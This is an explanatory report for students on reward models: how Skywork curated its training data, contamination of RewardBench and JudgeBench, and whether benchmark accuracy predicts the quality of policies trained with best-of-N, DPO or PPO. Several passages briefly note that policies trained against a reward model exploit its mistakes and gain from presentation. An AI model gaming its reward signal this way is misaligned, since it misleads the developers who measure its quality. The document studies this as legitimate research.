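1. They trained a reward model on the pairs they had accepted so far.
2. They tested it on pairs that people had checked carefully, and noted where it was wrong or unsure.
3. They searched the unchecked pairs for ones that resembled those difficult cases.
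4. Several language models labelled the pairs they had found, with similar human-checked pairs in their instructions as examples.

The number of similar pairs to retrieve depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the correct preference. If p is 0.5 or less, the search returns eight pairs. Otherwise it returns 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A pair with p = 0.9 leads to one new pair, and a pair with p = 0.6 leads to four. Most of the new data therefore resembles the pairs on which the model does poorly.

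After that, people did no more labelling. Liu and colleagues sorted the remaining millions of pairs with two reward models, one of them trained only on human-checked pairs. They kept pairs whose original label agreed with the reward models and sent many of the doubtful ones to the language models. This left 26 million pairs for the main series. For the experimental "40M" model, they added the 14 million discarded pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped.

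Their experiments suggest that checking the data mattered much more than adding more of it. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve their initial model. An early 8B model trained on only about 290,000 checked pairs had a higher average score across six benchmarks than the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

They also compared ways of checking within a single cycle. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. They ran a further experiment on how the people worked.

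| What the labellers had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new data (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, language models and strict rules | 74.2 |

Each group of labels covered a different set of pairs, and the sets differed in quality by up to 0.6 points. That difference could explain the gain of 0.4 for labelling without help, but not the gain of 3.2 for the full procedure. Students who label their own pairs should probably label fewer and look things up.

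### Why a 3B specialist can come close to a larger general model

Skywork's 3B model scores 74.7, only 1.8 points below Claude Opus 4 used as a judge. One reason is that judging an answer is a narrower task than writing one. The 3B model only has to detect features that separate better answers from worse ones. It learned these from 26 million examples, while Claude worked from instructions in a prompt.

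The other reason is the way RewardBench 2 averages its domains.

| Domain | Skywork 3B | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 76.2 | 82.7 | 75.5 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 45.6 | 41.9 | 61.9 |
| Math | 69.4 | 74.9 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 89.5 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 96.0 | 86.2 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 67.7 | 83.7 | 81.1 |
| Overall | 74.7 | 76.5 | 79.5 |

The 3B model leads both chat models on Safety and Focus. Without those two domains, its average is 6 points below Claude's and 12 below Gemini's. On Math it trails Gemini by 20 points, because spotting a wrong solution often requires working out the right one.

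Trained reward models may have an especially large advantage on Focus, because its rejected answers come from slightly altered prompts and developers use the same method to make training data. Nvidia's team, for instance, had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite prompts to be slightly off-topic, then used the answers to the rewritten prompts as rejected answers. Training on many such pairs prepares a reward model for this domain, even if its developer didn't have the benchmark in mind.

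Specialized training helps large models too. LMUnit, which is built on a 72B model, scores more than 7 points above the 3B model. How a small model compares with a large one can also depend on the benchmark. Skywork's 1.7B model averages 75.2 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the 70B INF-ORM, but scores 8 points lower than INF-ORM on RewardBench 2.

### Benchmark prompts in the training data

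All these comparisons assume that the models had not trained on the test data. The best-documented case in which this assumption failed involves an earlier Skywork dataset of 80,000 pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used it to train the reward model that then led RewardBench, and other developers built on the same data. Of the top 20 models on the original leaderboard, 16 later turned out to share that reward model's base model or to have trained on very similar data.

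In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Nathan Lambert (posting as natolambert) searched the dataset for RewardBench prompts. His script flagged a prompt if it shared at least seven consecutive words with a training prompt.

| Category | Matches | Pairs in category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37 | 358 | 10% |
| Chat Hard | 41 | 456 | 9% |
| Safety | 65 | 740 | 9% |
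| Reasoning: maths | 233 | 447 | 52% |
| Reasoning: code | 297 | 984 | 30% |

The script found 673 matches, or 23% of the benchmark. The true share may be lower, because the script searches six parts of the dataset separately and can count a prompt twice. A seven-word overlap may also be a stock phrase, though some matches were long and unmistakable, such as a request to play a version of "20 Questions" about the user's personality.

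Apparently nobody had copied the prompts on purpose. Most of the overlap came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset whose makers gave Llama 3.1 405B an empty conversation and had it generate the user's message. Lambert's best guess is that Meta had trained Llama on some of the RewardBench prompts and that the model sometimes reproduced them. Overlap can also arise when a benchmark takes prompts from training data, as with some of the LLMBar prompts in RewardBench, which came from Alpaca, a popular training set.

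The Skywork team released a cleaned dataset, and Lambert added a warning flag to the leaderboard. Reward models trained on the cleaned data scored slightly higher on RewardBench, with the 8B model going from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27B model from 93.8 to 94.3. Their scores should have fallen if the overlap had inflated the original ones. A shared prompt doesn't necessarily reveal which answer is better, and RewardBench's correct maths solutions are human-written references, which the Magpie data wouldn't normally contain. Overlap would be a much more serious problem if a dataset also contained the benchmark's answers.

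A student can adapt Lambert's script to their own training data by changing a few things, mainly the dataset name and the columns the script reads. They can then report accuracy with and without the flagged items.

For the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 series, Liu and colleagues removed any training pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt, then ran stricter checks that also covered the answers. They have not released the data, so others cannot repeat the search. Zhilin Wang found the results suspiciously good. He notes that matching runs of words misses paraphrased prompts and multiple-choice questions with reordered options. Wang has a stake in this, since he is the lead author of the HelpSteer2 dataset and his reward models compete in the same rankings.

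JudgeBench, another public benchmark, has 154 knowledge questions with an instruction to give the final answer letter five times in a row, as in "KKKKK". The repetition is unrelated to the knowledge being tested. Wang removed the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers, then scored five Skywork models again.

| Skywork model | Drop in points | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
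|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 8B, 40M | 13.6 | 80.5 | 66.9 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 5.9 | 69.5 | 63.6 |
| First series, Llama 8B, v0.2 | 5.8 | 59.7 | 53.9 |
| First series, Llama 8B, v0.1 | 5.5 | 58.5 | 53.0 |
| V2, Llama 8B (main model) | 4.6 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

The 40M model lost about 21 questions, compared with seven to nine for the others, and fell behind the main 8B model. This looks like overfitting to the format of JudgeBench. Wang says the benchmark was possibly in the training data, but the result doesn't prove it. The main 8B model, which scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2, had the smallest drop of the five. So the test gives a student a reason to avoid using the 40M model's 86.5 as a target, but no reason to avoid the 84.1.

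Wang is also suspicious of the base model. Llama 3.1 8B is older than Qwen3 8B, yet it produces a much better reward model with the same preference data. Lambert suspects that Llama had already been trained on some of the benchmark prompts, which would help explain the gap. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama also leads by 5.9 points on RewardBench 2, and most of those prompts were unreleased when Meta trained Llama 3.1.

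### Tuning to the original RewardBench

A developer can also fit a benchmark without training on its prompts, by keeping whichever dataset or setting raises the score. Malik and colleagues suspect this happened with the original RewardBench, because scores on the two versions agree less closely for other developers' models than for their own.

The published numbers only weakly support this. Liu and colleagues list both scores for 24 reward models from outside Ai2, four of them older Skywork models, and the two scores correlate at about 0.87. For the 17 models that Malik and colleagues trained, the correlation is 0.97, but it drops to about 0.90 without the three lowest scorers. In these two sets of models, most of the apparent difference in correlation comes from a few very poor models, not from tuning.

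Models with nearly equal scores on the original RewardBench can score very differently on RewardBench 2. InternLM2-20B, ArmoRM and Skywork's 1.7B model all score between 90.2 and 90.4 on the original, but 56.3, 66.5 and 68.3 on RewardBench 2. These gaps could come from tuning or from the new domains, since the original doesn't separately test factual accuracy, exact constraints or ties. A student whose model matches a published one on the original RewardBench should run both on RewardBench 2 before claiming they are equally good.

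### Preference for related models, and tied ratings

Researchers had already found that language models acting as judges tend to favour their own writing. Malik and colleagues looked for the same bias in scalar reward models. For each of 977 prompts, they had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank eight answers, each from a different language model.

Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own family somewhat higher than the other groups did. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference mix also ranked Tulu's answers higher than those trained on Skywork's data did. But the base model still had an effect when the training data was the same.

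A Llama-based reward model's preference for Llama's answers raises its benchmark score when Llama wrote the chosen answer and lowers it when Llama wrote a rejected one. In Precise Instruction Following, all four answers come from the same model, so the preference cancels out. In the other subsets, the answers come from a range of models that includes versions of Llama, Qwen, Claude and GPT-4o but no Google model, so Claude as a judge can favour its own answers but Gemini can't. The effect is probably small, because the preference is slight and the models are so varied. It could be much larger in a student's own test set. For example, if Qwen writes all the good answers and Llama all the bad ones, a Qwen-based reward model has an unfair advantage.

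Judges that give ratings lose part of a point whenever the right answer ties for the top rating. Suppose a judge gives the right answer and one wrong answer the same top rating on 40 of the 475 Factuality items, but would have picked the right one each time if forced to choose. It loses 20 points, which lowers its Factuality score by 4.2 percentage points and its overall score by 0.7. Scalar models rarely have this problem. Ties make up only about 2% of the results in the Stanford database.

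Malik and colleagues reported the better of two judging methods. This helps with ties but slightly favours the judges, because the choice was made using the benchmark itself. They also warn that the companies' safety filters may have blocked some Safety items. If so, a judge's Safety score partly measures the filter. For a fair comparison, a student should fix one prompt and one method in advance and count blocked items separately.

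### What a class project shares with production work

Nvidia's team trained its 72B reward model with the same Bradley-Terry loss as a student's 0.6B model, also for a single epoch. They used 82,000 pairs, which a student can handle. About 46,000 of these came from two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

Students can also reproduce the effects of data on a small scale by training the same base model on two datasets and comparing the domain scores. Malik and colleagues did this on a larger scale, and the smaller experiment should reveal similar trade-offs. Nvidia met one of these trade-offs when its policies scored 14 to 21 points lower on a test of following exact instructions after the helpfulness stage. The team partly blamed a reward model that favoured generally pleasing answers over ones that followed instructions strictly, and needed a further training stage to fix the problem.

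Presentation also affects small models' scores more, as Nvidia's team observed. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies style and content separately, Skywork's 0.6B model gets 90.3% on the easy items but 54.8% on the hard ones, where the wrong answer is better presented than the right one. Skywork's main 8B model gets 97.0% and 86.5%. A student can expect their own model to have the same weakness, possibly to a greater degree.

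A student normally trains a reward model once, on answers that other people's models wrote some time ago, so the exercise leaves out what happens once a policy starts to change. In the InstructGPT project, OpenAI had labellers compare some answers from policies already trained with PPO, and used those comparisons in later reward models. Liu and colleagues retrained eight times, though on existing answers rather than those of a policy in training. A class can try one such cycle by collecting the held-out pairs that the reward model gets wrong, finding similar pairs in the unused data, checking their labels by hand and training again.

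Production teams also have to handle outputs that no benchmark contains. Nvidia's policies generated up to 12,000 tokens per answer, including long reasoning that the team removed before scoring. When a policy mixed other languages into an English conversation, the team scored the answer 10 points below the lowest score in the batch, because the reward model's scores had no fixed lower limit. RewardBench items are mostly single questions with fairly short answers. Tasks that involve web browsing or many steps need separate benchmarks, and Malik and colleagues list several.

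A student can't get most of the private data. Nvidia's team added roughly 36,000 pairs of its own, and Skywork has not released its 26 million checked pairs. If a student's 0.6B model scores 10 points below Skywork's, the student can't tell how much of the gap comes from the number of pairs, the checking, or prompts that happen to resemble the test.

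## What benchmark accuracy predicts about the resulting policy

A 10-point benchmark gap between a student's reward model and a published one matters if the lower-scoring model would also pick worse answers or train a worse policy. Several research teams have tested whether benchmark scores predict these outcomes by scoring a set of reward models, using each with the same policy, and comparing the results. The scores predicted best-of-N results fairly well, but the findings for trained policies conflict.

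### Best-of-N sampling

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 model fine-tuned on example answers but not on preferences, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests: GSM8K and MATH (maths), HumanEval+ (programming), BBH (reasoning puzzles), PopQA (facts), IFEval (exact instructions) and AlpacaEval 2 (general chat). Each reward model picked one of the 16 answers, and the team graded it as if it were the policy's only reply.

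Across 113 data points, the average RewardBench 2 score and the average best-of-N result on the seven tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.87. A straight-line fit would therefore account for about three quarters of the variance in the best-of-N results (0.87² ≈ 0.76).

Of the benchmark's domains, Factuality had the highest correlation with results on the seven tests, perhaps because false statements make almost any kind of answer worse. The Math domain predicted GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ especially well. Focus and Ties had lower correlations because none of the seven tests directly measures what they measure. IFEval and PopQA were harder to predict, but their results also correlated less with those of the other tests, so the benchmark may not be the cause.

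Malik and colleagues chose a weak policy to write the answers because the stronger ones they tried (the finished Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct) got too many of the 16 answers right. When 15 of 16 answers are right, picking one at random gives 94% accuracy, so a perfect reward model can add only 6 points, compared with 62 points when six are right and random picking gives 38%. With the stronger policies, the seven tests also stopped correlating with one another.

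The 0.87 correlation was therefore measured with a fairly weak policy on tests it often fails. A student who uses a strong policy on easy questions should expect a lower correlation, because the choice between answers matters less.

Specialized benchmarks may also predict best-of-N results. In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a reward-model benchmark from multi-session counselling dialogues. They report that benchmark scores correlate positively with best-of-N results on the same kind of dialogue.

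### Seventeen PPO runs

PPO is a harder test for the benchmark because the policy changes as it trains. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 of their own reward models, starting each run from Tulu 3 8B SFT and using prompts from the Tulu preference mix. All 17 share the policy's tokenizer, because mixing tokenizers complicates PPO. As a result, none of them is based on Qwen.

The trained policies were graded on nine tasks. The starting policy averages 54.1 on these tasks. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which was trained on the same preference data, averages 60.3, a useful target for the trained policies.

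| No. | Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tulu 3 8B RL | Both mixes | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both mixes | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Tulu 3 8B RL | Both mixes | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| 6 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
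| 7 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 8 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 9 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| 10 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| 11 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| 13 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both mixes | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
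| 14 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both mixes | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| 15 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| 16 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The first nine reward models belong to the Tulu 3 family, as does the policy, and were trained on data that includes the Tulu mix. Their benchmark scores range from 49.8 to 68.5, but the nine resulting policies all score between 59.5 and 60.7. The best of these policies was trained with reward model 8, which has the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine.

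Below that range, benchmark accuracy does predict worse results. Reward model 10, which scored 41.4, produced less than half the usual gain. Number 11 left the policy's performance unchanged, and number 12, which scores the wrong answer higher most of the time, made it much worse.

The three Llama-based reward models have the highest benchmark scores in the table and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but the policies trained with them improved by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Reward model 15 scores 69.5 on the benchmark and reward model 10 scores 41.4, yet the policies trained with each average 56.4. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs for these mismatched reward models with a weaker KL penalty and still found the gap.

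According to Malik and colleagues, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) had already found something similar to the plateau among the first nine, with reward models of different benchmark accuracies performing about equally well in PPO. The results of the 17 runs may exaggerate the plateau, however, because Malik and colleagues tried several settings for each reward model and reported the best intermediate checkpoint. If a poor reward model improves the policy at first and then damages it, the reported score reflects the early gain but not the later damage.

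### Recalculating the correlation

The table contains everything a student needs to calculate how well the benchmark predicted the PPO results. For benchmark scores x and policy scores y, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The 17 benchmark scores average 56.6 and the 17 policy scores average 57.1. The Pearson correlation between them is 1,118 / 1,562, or 0.72. In Python, `np.corrcoef(x, y)[0, 1]` gives the same result, where `x` and `y` are the two lists of scores.

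Reward model 12, which has flipped labels, accounts for most of the correlation. It is 50.5 points below average on the benchmark, and its policy is 19.1 points below average. Multiplying the two gives 966, or 86% of the 1,118 total.

| Reward models included | Number | Benchmark and PPO | Benchmark and best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | +0.72 | +0.91 |
| Without number 12 | 16 | +0.21 | +0.87 |
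| Without any flipped labels | 14 | −0.72 | +0.65 |
| Strong Tulu-based models (1–9) | 9 | −0.26 | +0.71 |

Leaving out all three models with flipped labels makes the correlation between benchmark accuracy and PPO results negative. The 14 remaining models are a better guide to a real choice, since nobody would choose the other three for a real project. Among these 14, benchmark accuracy still predicts best-of-16 results reasonably well. Best-of-16 results are no better than the benchmark at predicting PPO results, with a correlation of −0.54 across the same models.

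A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, is much less sensitive to extreme values. Across all 17 reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark and PPO scores is about −0.04. A student who reports a Pearson correlation should therefore also calculate the rank correlation and plot the points.

The 14 models fall into two clusters. Models 1 to 9 average 60.6 on the benchmark and 60.1 after PPO, while the five mismatched models average 69.4 and 56.4. The correlation is negative (−0.72) because the models that score higher on the benchmark also have a different base model or different training data, so it doesn't show that accuracy harms a policy.

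The correlation of −0.26 among the first nine models is very weak evidence, since its 95% interval runs from about −0.79 to +0.49. The nine policies differ by at most 1.2 points, and reward models 4 and 7, which were trained with identical settings, produced policies 0.8 points apart, so most of the variation among the nine could be noise. The best-of-16 correlation for the same nine models is also unreliable, because it falls from 0.71 to about 0.35 when model 9 is left out.

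### Separating lineage from training data

A few of the 17 runs differ in only one respect, so comparing them can show whether the base model or the data did more harm. Reward models 2, 4, 7, 13, 14, 15 and 17 were all trained for one epoch at the same learning rate.

Reward models 4, 7 and 15 also share the Tulu data. Replacing the Tulu base with Llama Instruct raises the benchmark score by about 10 points, from 60.0 and 58.9 to 69.5, but lowers the policy's score from 59.5 and 60.3 to 56.4. The same change with both data mixes, from model 2 to models 13 and 14, raises the benchmark score by more than 4 points and lowers the policy's score by 4.6 to 5.9 points.

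Training data seems to matter less. Number 17 has the right base model but was trained only on the Skywork mix, while the PPO prompts came from the Tulu mix. It beats numbers 4 and 7 by about 6 points on the benchmark, but its policy scores 1.0 to 1.8 points lower than theirs. That loss is not much larger than the difference between repeated runs, although number 16, also trained only on Skywork data, did even worse. Training on both mixes avoided the loss.

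"Lineage" has quite a narrow meaning here, since Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model. A student can't assume that two models are well matched just because both have Llama in their names.

The evidence for a lineage effect is also incomplete, because every run started from the same policy. Llama-based reward models might be worse for PPO under these settings, whatever the policy. A natural control would be to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the same reward models. If lineage is the cause, the Llama-based ones should then produce better policies than the others.

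For PPO, Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's data and settings to a checkpoint related to one's own policy, rather than using that reward model directly. For best-of-N sampling, they consider it reasonable to pick a ready-made reward model by its benchmark score.

### A test with human votes

Frick and colleagues report a much more positive result for trained policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first contains 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. The second contains 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, each with 32 answers from the same model. In this part, a reward model has to score the correct answers above the incorrect ones.

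To test whether PPE accuracy predicts anything about the resulting policy, the team trained one policy with each of nine popular reward models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct first wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen answer in a preference pair. The rejected answer came from a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for every reward model. The team then used DPO to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each reward model's set of pairs.

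Chatbot Arena users compared the policies blind for six days in September 2024 and cast 12,190 votes. The table lists the resulting Arena scores beside each reward model's accuracy on the checkable part of PPE.

| Reward model | PPE correctness accuracy | Policy's Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
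| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.64 | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.61 | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.63 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.61 | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

The best and worst trained policies are 44 Elo points apart, which on the usual scale means the best would win about 56% of votes between them. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from, although the differences are within the margin of error.

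Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. InternLM2's 20B reward model is more accurate than its 7B one on the checkable questions, but the policy it produced scored 31 points lower, and the two intervals don't overlap. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

Frick and colleagues report a 77% correlation between their evaluations and the Arena results. The best predictor was plain accuracy on the human votes. More elaborate measures, such as how well a reward model reproduced the overall ranking of 20 chatbots, predicted almost nothing. Among the tests with checkable answers, maths was the most informative. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories also predicted the results better than its average accuracy did, with the correlation peaking at 0.80. The team suggests that a policy can exploit any one weakness,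 which a high average may hide.

By contrast, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena results. For example, Skywork's 27B reward model had led RewardBench, but the policy trained with it did no better than the untrained model.

With only nine policies, the correlation is estimated imprecisely: the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The team's two main charts also show at least 74 combinations of measure and prompt category, and the highest of 74 correlations will tend to overstate how well the benchmark predicts the resulting policy's performance.

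Such results are fragile. The rounded accuracies in the table correlate with the Arena scores at about 0.60, but at only about 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B. Evan Frick is also first author on the report on the Athene models, which took the top two places. Users didn't know which model wrote each answer, so this doesn't make their votes unreliable, but it makes testing the benchmark on independent reward models more important.

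### Could both results be right?

The range of reward models doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. Frick and colleagues chose only high-scoring models, and a narrow range of scores normally makes a correlation harder to find.

Another possibility is that PPE is a better benchmark. Malik and colleagues ran their 17 reward models on PPE, RM-Bench and the original RewardBench, so the same calculation can test this.

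| Benchmark | Correlation with PPO, all 17 | Without flipped labels, 14 |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | +0.72 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | +0.81 | −0.81 |
| RM-Bench | +0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE, checkable answers | +0.78 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human votes | +0.89 | −0.29 |

Every benchmark loses its positive correlation with policy performance when the deliberately bad models are left out, and better test questions alone don't fix this. PPE's human votes do best, but their correlation of −0.29 among 14 models is still no help in choosing a model.

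The training method probably explains more. In the PPE experiment, each reward model scored only answers from the original policy and picked the best of 16. DPO then trained the policy on those choices. This is closer to best-of-N sampling than to PPO, where the policy keeps changing. If a benchmark predicts which reward models choose well from a fixed set of answers, it should predict results better in this experiment than in PPO.

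But the method can't be the whole explanation, because RewardBench failed in the same experiment in which PPE succeeded. One difference is that PPE closely matches how the team trained and judged the policies. Its human votes come from Chatbot Arena, 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from the same pool of votes, and Chatbot Arena users judged the results. Success on RewardBench also depends on code and safety, which may matter little to those voters. Malik and colleagues instead graded their PPO policies on nine tasks from Ai2's own suite.

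A reward model's lineage is less helpful for predicting the policy's score. Skywork's 8B reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same checkpoint as the policy, but the policy trained with it scored 1176, against 1178 before training, so a matching checkpoint is evidently not enough to make a reward model useful. The reward model's preference data may have been a poor match for the Arena prompts, as with the Skywork-only models in the PPO runs, or lineage may matter less for DPO.

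The two results are compatible if PPE's 77% applies only to policies trained with one round of response selection and DPO, and judged by people with similar tastes. Frick and colleagues say that other training methods, including PPO, need separate tests. Using the same reward models to train policies with both DPO and PPO, then judging all the policies in the same way, would show how much of the conflict comes from the training method.

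### Reward models with known errors

Wen and colleagues started every reward model from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which they also used as the policy, so the models did not differ in lineage. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data but randomly flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true judge of quality and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs.

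Accuracy in this experiment means how often a copy agrees with the judge on the pairs in RewardBench. To measure the effect on the policy, the team compared the improvement from training with the copy to the improvement from training with the judge itself:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{J(\text{trained with the copy}) - J(\text{start})}{J(\text{trained with the judge}) - J(\text{start})}$$

Here J is the average score the judge gives a policy's answers. If the starting policy scores 1.0, the policy trained with the copy scores 2.2, and the policy trained with the judge scores 3.0, the ratio is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6, so training with the copy achieves 60% of the gain from training with the judge.

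| | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate copy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row shows the result of always picking the most accurate copy. A value of 1 would mean that its policy always came first among the nine, and always coming second would give 0.5. For PPO, picking by accuracy therefore gave a good policy but often not the best one.

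The 12 Tulu-based reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on data including the Tulu mix show a similar pattern. Their benchmark and PPO scores have a correlation of 0.88, again mostly because of the flipped labels, so here too accuracy helps to separate good reward models from seriously damaged ones. But the ten models in the Wen study differ only in which labels were flipped, whereas real reward models also differ in base model, training prompts and which responses they score highly. The true judge in the Wen study is itself a reward model of the same kind, so the experiment doesn't measure how people would rate the policies. Wen and colleagues also ran PPO without the usual KL penalty.

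In later experiments that changed the test data, accuracy on a category of prompts was a decent guide to best-of-N results in that category, with rank correlations of 0.72 for code and 0.61 for maths. With PPO, the correlation for maths dropped to about 0.15. A student designing a test set therefore can't assume that a reward model with a high maths score will make a PPO-trained policy better at maths.

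Rewriting the test prompts also affected the rank correlation with PPO results more than the correlation with best-of-N results. The PPO correlation kept falling as GPT-4o rewrote a larger share of the prompts, even when the rewritten prompts had the same meaning.

In this experiment, taking the test answers from the policy that the reward model will train raised the rank correlation for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered it for best-of-N from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the answers mattered more. The most informative pairs for best-of-N had a middling answer and a poor one, while those for PPO had a very good answer and a middling one, perhaps because a policy trained with PPO soon stops giving poor answers.

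Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the PPO rank correlation from about 0.64 to 0.67, a small gain compared with the spread of the results. Calibration error was almost unrelated to policy quality.

### How Nvidia used RewardBench

Wang and colleagues chose the reward model for Nemotron-Cascade mainly by its RewardBench score. They found that models with low scores usually led to poorly aligned policies, but the highest-scoring model did not always produce the best policy. They add that reinforcement learning introduces its own variation, so a single training run may rank two close reward models in the wrong order.

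They also trained reward models of four sizes from the Qwen 2.5 Instruct series. RewardBench scores rose with size, from 92.0 at 7B to 93.2 at 14B, 93.6 at 32B and 95.2 at 72B. In this case, the 72B reward model, which scored highest on RewardBench, also produced the best policy on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat.

The team found clear differences in training between the 7B and 72B reward models, although their scores were only 3 points apart. Smaller reward models gave noisier scores and needed extra measures to keep training stable, including a KL penalty and adjustments to the reward, neither of which the 72B model needed. The policies trained with smaller reward models also lost more of their Arena-Hard score when the graders corrected for style, which suggests that part of their apparent gain came from presentation. A difference of a few points near the top of RewardBench can therefore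 matter when a student compares a small reward model with a production one.

Nvidia's experience also complicates the advice to match lineages, because it suggests that a large reward model can work well with a policy from a different generation of models if the prompts are familiar. The policies started from Qwen3 base models and the reward model from Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, yet this stage improved nearly every test result. The team took its prompts from the reward model's training data because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

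The team also tried Qwen3 14B as the base for a reward model. With its reasoning mode off, it scored 91.7 on RewardBench, compared with 93.2 for the Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. The results from the 17 PPO runs suggest that the Qwen3 reward model might still train a better Qwen3 policy. Selecting by RewardBench score would rule it out before anyone had tested this.

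## Why an accurate reward model can train a poor policy

In the 17 PPO runs, the three most accurate reward models trained some of the weakest policies. Accuracy doesn't show how far apart two scores are, why the better answer scored higher, or how the model scores answers that weren't collected in advance, all of which matter during training. A policy trained to get high scores also tends to find the reward model's mistakes.

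### Reward variance

Reinforcement learning makes answers more likely if they score above the policy's average, and less likely if they score below it. If all the answers that the policy is likely to write get nearly the same score, training has little to work with, even if the reward model orders them perfectly. Reward variance measures this spread for one prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left(r(x,y) - \bar r\right)^2$$

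where r̄ is the policy's average score on that prompt. Each answer counts in proportion to its probability, so an answer that the policy almost never writes contributes little unless its score is extreme.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues prove that low variance makes training slow. Let V be the average reward variance over the training prompts, measured on the starting policy. The time until the policy's expected reward rises by a given amount is then at least proportional to

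$$V^{-1/3}$$

This minimum applies to any reward tracked, including the true one. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. Researchers already knew that the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, shrinks with the variance. The new result is that the gradient can't grow back quickly, because its rate of change is small too.

The proof assumes that scores lie in a fixed range, that each update is infinitely small, and that the algorithm uses the exact gradient. Real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. The stated bound also omits constants that depend on the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the network.

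Two further theorems use a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer. In the first, a perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while another that gets almost every pair wrong improves it quickly. The inaccurate model works because it gives one very good answer a high score and all the others low scores. In the second theorem, each of two reward models trains one group of policies quickly and another extremely slowly, because the faster group sometimes writes the good answer that the model rewards and the slower group almost never does.

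These theorems prove that such reward models can exist, but not that they are common. The bound implies that training is slow when variance is low, but high variance doesn't guarantee progress.

### A worked example with four answers

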